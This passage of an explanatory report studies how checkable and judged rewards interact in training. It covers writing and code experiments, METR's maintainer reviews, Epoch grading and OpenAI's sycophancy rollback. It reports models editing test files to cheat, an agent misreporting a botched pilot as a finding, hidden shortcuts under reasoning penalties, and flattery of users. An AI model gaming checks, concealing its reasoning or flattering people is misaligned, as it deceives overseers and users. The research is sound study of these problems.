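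The effect of an error also depends on which answers it concerns. In the paper on following two rules at once, Shang and colleagues sort errors into three types:

- Harmful errors give too high a score to a poor answer. Even if the model never settles on that answer, the error can slow its progress toward better ones.
- Benign errors concern answers that the model hardly ever writes, or give the wrong score to an answer that would score below average anyway.
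- Beneficial errors give too low a score to a mediocre answer that the model writes often, which keeps training from getting stuck on it.

A judge that scores competent but dull stories too low could therefore teach a model to write well faster than an accurate judge would. The proofs cover a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. In experiments with real language models, measures of accuracy that allow for these differences usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though their predictions were sometimes still weak.

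### Creative writing with constraints

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on creative writing with a judge for quality and a checker for constraints such as word limits. The judge was a reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons. The checker passed a response only if it met every constraint in the prompt. In one example, the task is to write an advertising slogan of at most 15 words. The judge gives a 13-word slogan 8.9 and a 16-word slogan 9.0, so training on the judge's scores alone would reinforce the slogan that breaks the limit.

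The fixed-weight baseline puts the checker's and judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. This can still reinforce a violation when most of the group breaks the rules. Suppose three slogans are too long and have quality scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, while a fourth is short enough and has a quality score of 0.4. The checker gives the first three 0 and the fourth 1, so the averages are 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.39. The first slogan gets a positive advantage because its average is above the mean, even though it is too long.

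RLMR's dynamic weighting instead subtracts a penalty from every response that breaks a constraint. The penalty is just large enough to put the best of them a set distance below the group's mean:

penalty = (n × best violating score + n × distance − sum of scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses and k is the number of violations. In the paper's example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a constraint, and the distance is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, which lowers the second score to 4. The new mean is 5, so the violating response is now below average and training makes it less likely. The full method also discards groups that are of little use for training, such as those in which every response fails the check, and replaces them with groups from new prompts.

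The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench and WriteEval use language models to judge writing quality. The WriteEval score is the share of 890 prompts on which the model's answer beat a reference answer that human experts had picked from the work of six strong models. ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
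|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Judge only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Checker only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Both, fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| Both, dynamic weights, no filtering | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Both, dynamic weights and filtering | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Writing quality declined when only the checker gave rewards, and constraint following declined when only the judge gave them. Performance on each goal fell when that goal wasn't scored, regardless of which was easier to measure.

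There is no clear sign that adding the checker crowded out writing quality, compared with training on the judge alone. Adding it at fixed weights raised the WritingBench score from 7.05 to 7.13 and lowered the WriteEval score from 8.0% to 6.4%. The WriteEval drop is about 14 of 890 prompts and could be due to chance. With dynamic weights, both scores ended above those of the judge-only run, even though this method puts the constraints first.

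There is more evidence of crowding out in the other direction. Adding the judge at fixed weights lowered the ComplexBench score by 10 points compared with the checker-only run, to slightly below its starting level. But the score on IFEval, which also measures constraint following, rose by about a point.

The two tests also gave different results for the checker-only run, which raised the score on ComplexBench by 9 points but not on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can verify, such as word counts. The checker in RLMR was a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote a checklist for each prompt and checked responses against it. The trained model may have learned to satisfy Qwen's checklists more than the constraints themselves, or the tests may contain different kinds of constraint.

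A checker can improve writing because constraints on length and format block some exploits of the reward model. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which Liao and colleagues interpret as such exploitation. Much of the improvement also came from filtering. The full method scored 0.80 points higher on WritingBench than fixed weights did, and dynamic weighting alone accounts for 0.21 of those points.

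On 200 WriteEval prompts, people preferred the full method's results to the judge-only model's in 45.5% of cases and to the fixed-weight model's in 33.5%, with ties allowed. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure. The full method also beat fixed weights on both writing tests with three other models, but Liao and colleagues ran the judge-only and checker-only comparisons only on Qwen2.5-32B.

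### Correct fixes that rewrite the program

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied qualities that a checkable reward leaves out in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair faulty Python programs, rewarding it for passing the tests and instructing it to correct the code without rewriting everything from scratch. The model learned to pass more tests, but by rewriting the programs, whereas the human fixes in the data usually changed little.

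To preserve the human style, they added a *discriminator*, a second model trained alongside the first to tell human fixes from generated ones. A fix then earned

reward = (1 if it passes the tests, otherwise 0) × (estimated probability that a human wrote it)

Training with the test reward and the discriminator together raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the test reward alone, and the edits were close in size to human fixes. With the discriminator alone, the edits stayed small but accuracy did not improve. In this case, a developer could have both accuracy and small edits with little loss of either.

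A program can easily measure the size of an edit by counting the tokens that differ between the faulty code and the fix, as Damani and colleagues did in their evaluation. The test reward did not include edit size, but this was not because it was hard to score.

A similar loss of variety, which is often blamed on mechanical checking, appeared in stories even though the reward came from a language model that compared each generated story with a human one. After training on this reward alone, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. The judge saw only one pair of stories at a time, so it could not detect that the model kept writing the same kind of story. With the discriminator added, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below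 the run with the judge alone, and its stories stayed closer to human ones in tone and style.

In a third experiment, the checker failed. Models had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code but could also edit the file that tested their solutions. Training on the test result, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, led to cheating in more than 96% of cases. With the discriminator as a learned judge, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. About 10% of the example solutions given to the discriminator also cheated, but once cheating became more common than that among the model's answers, the discriminator could use it to tell them from the examples.

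### When the judged goal gains more

In several joint runs, the judged goal improved more than the checkable one. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* describes a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers instead of scores. The model has a separate output layer for each goal and shares its other parameters between them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for accuracy and engagement on mathematics problems, with equal weights, and then combined the two layers. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.5%, while engagement, scored by a language model calibrated on human ratings, rose from 50.1% to 87.3%. When helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness were added as goals, accuracy was 72.5% and engagement was 85.9%.

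Accuracy lagged behind engagement, although accuracy was easier to measure. The starting model had probably already learned a good deal of mathematics but had little training in being engaging, so engagement was easier to improve.

The same researchers also applied optimization pressure without training the model. At each step of a solution, the model wrote several possible continuations, and a scoring model picked the best one. When the scoring model picked for accuracy alone, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 68.5% to 76.3% and engagement fell from 51.3% to 47.2%. In tutoring conversations about programming, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 71.3% and engagement fell from 33.8% to 26.6%.

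The drop in engagement is crowding out because it is measured against the same model without the selection. It resembles the effect on an unscored objective, since engagement played no part in the choice. Picking for engagement did not reduce accuracy in return. On the mathematics problems, it raised engagement to 71.9% and accuracy slightly, to 70.1%. Picking for accuracy reduced engagement less in models already trained for both goals. Their accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.0%, while engagement fell by 1.8 points.

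In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan trained the model LongCat-Flash on mathematics, code, instruction following and general writing in one run, with several rewards for each task. For writing, they combined a reward model's score, a rubric and a length reward, and capped the reward model's score whenever a response did badly on the rubric.

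Their method, RDPO, changes how GRPO combines the rewards. It puts the rewards on a common scale that limits the effect of extreme scores, then removes the correlation between them so that two rewards that measure nearly the same thing don't count twice. They tried it first on a smaller model of the same family.

| Model | Test | Before | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | IFEval (instructions) | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
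| LongCat-Flash | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 86.3 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| LongCat-Flash | HumanEval+ (code) | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| LongCat-Flash | Arena-Hard creative writing | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| Smaller model | IFEval (instructions) | 72.6 | 76.5 | 83.6 |
| Smaller model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.6 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| Smaller model | HumanEval+ (code) | 82.9 | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| Smaller model | Arena-Hard creative writing | 30.1 | 26.1 | 21.5 |

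On LongCat-Flash, creative writing improved greatly, while mathematics and code did not improve or got slightly worse. The smaller model showed the pattern people worry about, in which methods that did better on IFEval did worse on creative writing. GDPO fits this pattern, scoring 78.6 on IFEval and 24.0 on creative writing.

The smaller model's creative writing got worse in absolute terms, but no run trained the model on writing alone, so the writing rewards themselves may have caused the decline. For example, the reward for brevity may have made stories worse. Equalizing the rewards' influence did not help this model's creative writing, although theory suggests that a judged goal would benefit most from this change.

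### A judge and a checker for the same answers

A checker can also make many mistakes on a goal that counts as checkable. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on 250 mathematics problems whose answers can take many forms. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones, and another accepted only 10% of the right answers. A reward model with a low acceptance threshold accepted 92% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones.

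The HERO method uses the program to separate accepted from rejected answers and the reward model to rank the answers within each set. If the developers let the reward model shift scores by at most 0.05 in either set, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected answer can never score above an accepted one. When the program rejects every answer to a problem, the scores differ only by the reward model's small shifts, but the model being trained can still learn from those differences.

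The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 2,000 problems. Each cell shows accuracy on tests whose answers are easy to verify, then on tests whose answers are hard to verify.

| Reward | Trained on easily verified problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 48.2, 47.1 | 48.2, 47.1 |
| Judge only | 56.4, 54.6 | 55.1, 53.7 |
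| Checker only | 58.3, 57.1 | 47.4, 54.2 |
| Both (HERO) | 62.0, 66.3 | 56.8, 56.5 |

Training with the checker worked better than training with the judge on problems the checker could verify. On problems it couldn't verify, training with the judge led to much better results on the easy tests and about the same results on the hard ones. Combining the two worked better than using either alone in each setting. Most of the added benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected answers, which gives the model some credit for answers that are nearly right.

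A more powerful judge hardly helped. When Tao and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one, the average on the easily verified tests rose from 62.0 to 62.8, while accuracy on one of the hard tests fell from 73.2 to 71.4. The judge and the checker scored the same goal, so training could not favor one's goal over the other's. The result is still relevant to the wider question because it shows that adding a noisy judge to a precise checker can work better than using the checker alone.

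### Easy and hard items in one rubric

Judged goals can also compete with one another. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended prompts, each with its own rubric. A language model scored every criterion from 0 to 10, and the reward depended on a weighted sum of these scores. They called a criterion easy if the starting model averaged above 8.5 on it and hard if it averaged below 5.

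The method reduces a criterion's weight as the best current responses come closer to satisfying it, much like the saturation-aware weighting for checkable rewards. In the main setting, it multiplies the weight by roughly (1 − s)², where s is the share of the maximum score already reached. A criterion with s = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight, and one with s = 0.5 keeps 25%. The method then rescales the weights so that their total is unchanged.

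| Model, general prompts | Criteria | Before | Fixed weights | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 3.24 | 5.24 | 5.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 9.37 | 9.51 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hard | 2.87 | 4.82 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Easy | 9.31 | 9.45 | 9.44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard | 2.74 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Easy | 9.32 | 9.46 | 9.45 |

With fixed weights, the hard criteria ended far below the easy ones, but they gained about two points while the easy ones, already near the maximum, gained 0.14. Some of the gain on the hard criteria may not be real improvement, because Huang and colleagues picked them for the starting model's low scores, and scores picked for being low tend to rise when measured again. The comparison between the two kinds of weighting doesn't have this flaw, and it shows that fixed weights held the hard criteria back by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Shifting weight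 to the hard criteria barely lowered scores on the easy ones.

A language model scored all the criteria, so the gap between them can't come from some being scored mechanically and others by a judge. The judge may have been less reliable on the hard criteria, but starting level and weight are enough to explain most of the pattern.

### Mixing, ordering and the missing comparison

Developers of released models have reported that the order of training matters. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Korean company Naver, says that training on human preferences after training on verifiable rewards slightly reduced the model's reasoning ability. The checkable skill declined because it was trained first and no longer earned rewards in the later stage. The developers then put both kinds of prompt in every batch, which preserved the gains from each. *Nemotron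 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning at NVIDIA that covers mathematics, code, chat, safety and many other areas. Companies seldom publish the separate runs that would show how much such a mixture reduces performance on each goal.

*Where and What to Reward?* includes a chat-only run, and comparing it with the mixed run showed the slight loss of open-ended quality mentioned at the start. But one reward model scored both the mathematics and the chat in the mixed run, so a difference between a checking program and a judge can't explain the loss. Having less practice at chat may be the whole cause. In a separate test on chat alone, smaller and presumably less accurate reward models did about as well as the main one.

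A few experiments isolate the crowding out of a judged goal. Selecting continuations for accuracy clearly lowered engagement, which had no weight in the selection. When both goals carried weight, as in RLMR with fixed weights and in the mixture of mathematics and chat, the losses were small or uncertain. None isolates crowding out caused by the judge's errors.

Separating the effect of a noisy judge from competition between the tasks would take four training runs on the same writing prompts, using an accurate judge and a noisy one, each with and without a checkable mathematics reward. Suppose adding mathematics lowers writing quality by 4 points under the accurate judge and by 10 under the noisy one. Noise would then account for 6 of the 10 points lost, and competition between the tasks for the other 4. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* varied the judge but had no competing goal. RLMR added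 one, but did not vary the judge.

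## AI work that passes its tests and is then graded by people

Outside researchers who can't see a developer's training runs can still score a released model's work twice, once with a program and once with people. The human grade serves as an audit measure, as NAEP did for the state tests in Kentucky and Texas. Software suits this comparison because programmers already use both kinds of check. Automated tests run the code, and a project's *maintainers* review each proposed change, or *patch*, before they *merge* it into the version everyone uses.

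### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes one such comparison. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR then ran tests that Claude had not seen, which the human programmers had written for their own solutions.

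Claude passed these tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

| Defect | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
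| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these defects. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed its tests, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole task.

Some of the missing qualities are as easy to check as whether code works. Programmers routinely use software to find formatting and type errors, and to count how many lines of new code the tests run. The project's tests for these tasks didn't check these qualities, so difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why the test score didn't reflect them. The study can't show whether Claude's training had rewarded these qualities.

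The patches that worked did not have worse documentation than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that Claude was giving up documentation to get the code working, but four patches are too few to rule it out.

A gap like this can also arise when a model is equally good at meeting every requirement. Suppose it meets each of the five requirements in the table 80% of the time, independently. Then 80% of its patches will contain working code, but only 0.8⁵, or 33%, will meet all five requirements. The test score will be 47 percentage points higher than the share of patches ready to merge. The same arithmetic applies to human programmers, so a fair comparison needs human patches that go through the same review.

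### Maintainers and a human baseline

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) added a baseline of human-written patches. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects that AI companies have often used to compare their models. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without being told which patches came from people.

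The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 24 points higher than their merge rates, once those rates were adjusted for how strict the maintainers were with anyone's code. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so about 11 of those points reflect the maintainers' strictness. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

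The baseline is uncertain, because a sample of 47 patches is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 55% to 81%. METR's error ranges don't include this uncertainty. Even if the true rate were 55%, a gap of about 16 points would remain.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives a reason to doubt this in general. Programmers write such tests for one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. These mistaken rejections seem rare in METR's data. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one.

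METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

### What the tests missed

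Maintainers who rejected a patch chose one main reason: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to solve the problem. A patch rejected for poor code quality fell short on a goal that the tests don't cover. A patch that passes the tests without solving the problem exposes a flaw in how the tests measure what they are meant to measure, so it resembles score inflation more than neglect of an unmeasured goal. More thorough tests could catch such a patch without measuring code quality.

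The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. The number of acceptable patches barely rose with Claude Opus 4, but many of its patches now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 but wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models, so models with similar test scores can differ in code quality.

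In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or their solutions. Contamination can inflate test scores, but it doesn't clearly explain the gap between those scores and maintainers' judgments, because a model that reproduced the human solution from memory would also produce a patch that maintainers like.

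### Whether mergeable code improved more slowly

Relative lag and absolute decline are both changes over time, so a gap measured at one moment can't distinguish them. METR also compared the trends. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year less than the test score (standard error 5.5), which is weak evidence of relative lag. The evidence is weaker still when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release, because the difference falls to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the merge rate rose faster than the test score, though this could also be chance.

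Part of the difference also arises because maintainers accept only some of the code that passes the tests, so the merge rate rises by fewer points than the test score even if the quality of passing code stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about 15 months later, passed on 63, a gain of about 35 points. If maintainers had always accepted the same adjusted share of passing code, 57% (33 divided by 58), the merge rate would have risen by only 20 points, and its growth would have been about 12 points a year slower than the test score's. METR found a slightly smaller difference than that, so the slower growth of the merge rate doesn't show that the quality of passing code fell behind.

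METR also converted both grades into a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
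| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is more than six times as long when measured by the tests as when measured by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers the large difference solid but the trend too noisy to interpret, because most of the problems take people similar amounts of time.

Maintainers would have merged more of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored low, but the study included no earlier OpenAI model to compare it with. These results therefore give no evidence of an absolute decline. Such evidence would require people to grade a later model below its predecessor on the same kind of work, as they did with the writing of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the next section discusses.

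Crowding out is even harder to establish. *Research Update* suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may explain why models do better on work that a program can grade. But neither METR study could compare a model with a copy trained without those rewards, so neither shows whether this training made the code less readable or less well documented.

### Hand-graded work in late 2026

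The models in METR's code reviews are more than a year old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since graded newer models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. Each model's score is the share of rubric items it met, judged by the same standards Epoch applies to employees.

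Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

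*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. In both the October and November rounds, Anthropic's model did better in the hand grading than Epoch's index of benchmark results would suggest. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied on the index. In October, Fable 5.1 was level with GPT-6 Astra in the hand grading, although it was behind on the index.

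The index therefore does not capture differences that matter in Epoch's work, but this is not evidence that training on checkable tasks caused them. If such training always reduced judgment by the same amount, two models with equal benchmark results should have had similar hand grades. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's hand grade also rose by 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. A lag in judged work may therefore depend on what each developer does.

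Epoch's choice of tasks can also make work judged by people appear to improve more slowly than it does. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. After Epoch removes solved tasks, the average covers only work that models still do badly.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's own November results: time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they started from a low level on some. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue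 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results fit relative lag but don't measure it, because hours of checkable work and ratings of an evaluation design have no common unit. Designing a useful evaluation may also be harder than the programming tasks, for people as well as models.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is further evidence that AI has improved at work graded by people. It contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, worth a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

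| Date | Best published score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Best agent at the index's launch |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The first two scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) gives the July figure as 16.1%. The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

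Better training doesn't explain all of this rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave models more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run.

If a second, equally skilled freelancer did every project and there were few ties, evaluators would presumably prefer the second version only about half the time. The 41.3% should then be compared with about 50% rather than 100%, which makes it much closer to professional quality than it sounds. The index has no such human baseline, but METR's study of maintainers had one.

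The index also shows that models succeed about as often on projects that took the freelancers a long time as on quick ones, which is a reason to doubt that the length of judged work explains models' failures. For example, models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours.

### An automated judge that overrated newer models

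Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set the judge's threshold to match the human evaluators on four earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
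|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it greatly overstated how much the new ones had improved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D software.

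As far as the Center for AI Safety reports, nobody had trained these models against this judge, so the inflation did not require optimization pressure from the judge. A developer who used the judge as a reward would risk worsening the problem by reinforcing work that looks finished. Judged work could then seem to improve as fast as checkable work when it had not.

A penalty can similarly distort a visible sign of a model's behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Both figures describe changes in that training run, not differences between released models.

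## Two OpenAI releases in which a less measured quality declined

OpenAI has admitted that two of its releases were worse in some respect than earlier models. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, far too eager to please its users. In January 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than a model released ten months earlier.

In the training experiments, researchers set the rewards for each run in advance, so only the training algorithm could favor one goal over another. In a company, pressure can shift in three places:

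- inside the optimizer, when the rewards stay the same but training raises one faster than another;
- in the choice of rewards, when developers add a reward or change its weight;
- in the company's decisions about what its staff work on and which results can stop a release.

A better algorithm, such as one that normalizes each reward separately, can correct only the shifts that arise inside the optimizer. The others come from human decisions and are more like a school's choice of timetable.

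### An update that flattered its users

The fullest account of the GPT-4o episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, and it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

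OpenAI trains these models on several rewards at once, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside other changes such as fresher data and updates to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

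A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless separately could have this effect together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one. The thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher, and another change adds 0.5 points to that answer's score. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher overall, by 0.4 or 0.5 points. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and training starts to reinforce it, although nobody has lowered the weight of the primary reward.

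OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no *ablation*, a set of training runs that each leave out one change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the update would have been sycophantic without the thumbs reward. OpenAI also changed its emphasis within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but in the later account it attributed the sycophancy to several changes. One of them was memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

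The episode is not a clear case of a measurable goal displacing an unmeasurable one. Thumbs are easy to count, but each one records a person's judgment, so user approval is a judged objective. It is also noisy, since people may press the button because an answer is right or because it is pleasant to read. OpenAI has not said what its primary signal consisted of, so there is no basis for assuming that it was harder to measure than approval. Sycophancy can be measured too, and although OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, it began adding one after the rollback.

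### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update on standard sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried it. The results of both generally looked good. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the test results and released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

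The A/B test was a poor check on the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so more of them in the test couldn't show that the answers had become more useful. Users who preferred agreeable answers could also have favored them in the side-by-side comparisons. The staff's impressions were a more independent check because, as far as OpenAI's account shows, training had not used them as a reward.

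Measurability probably mattered more in this decision than in the training. OpenAI had favorable figures from users and unfavorable impressions from a few experts, which were harder to express as a number, and it gave the figures more weight. The figures were also based on human judgment, but they combined many quick opinions, which OpenAI couldn't do with the experts' few careful ones.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

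In its two statements, OpenAI promised to

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other evaluations;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
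- give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight when it used feedback;
- announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The last promise is the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a modest update to ChatGPT's most-used model, has a section on limitations, such as answers in Japanese and Korean that can sound stilted. The promise to let testers' doubts stop a release is much harder for outsiders to check, because companies seldom announce the releases they cancel.

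Some evidence suggests that later models flattered people less. A review of GPT-5.2, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, quotes an informal ranking by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who sorted models into four groups by how well they avoided sycophancy. He put the April 2025 version of GPT-4o in the bottom group, a later version of it in the third, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in the second, and GPT-5.2 in the top group, although he was still unsure about very long conversations. OpenAI's new tests could explain this pattern, but so could other changes between the models.

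Users then complained about the opposite problem. Several people quoted in the review found GPT-5.2 cold, disagreeable or quick to quibble, and the review suggests this was probably related to its low sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant, the version for quick everyday questions, could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. A test for flattery does not measure these other parts of a model's personality.

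### Altman on the writing of GPT-5.2

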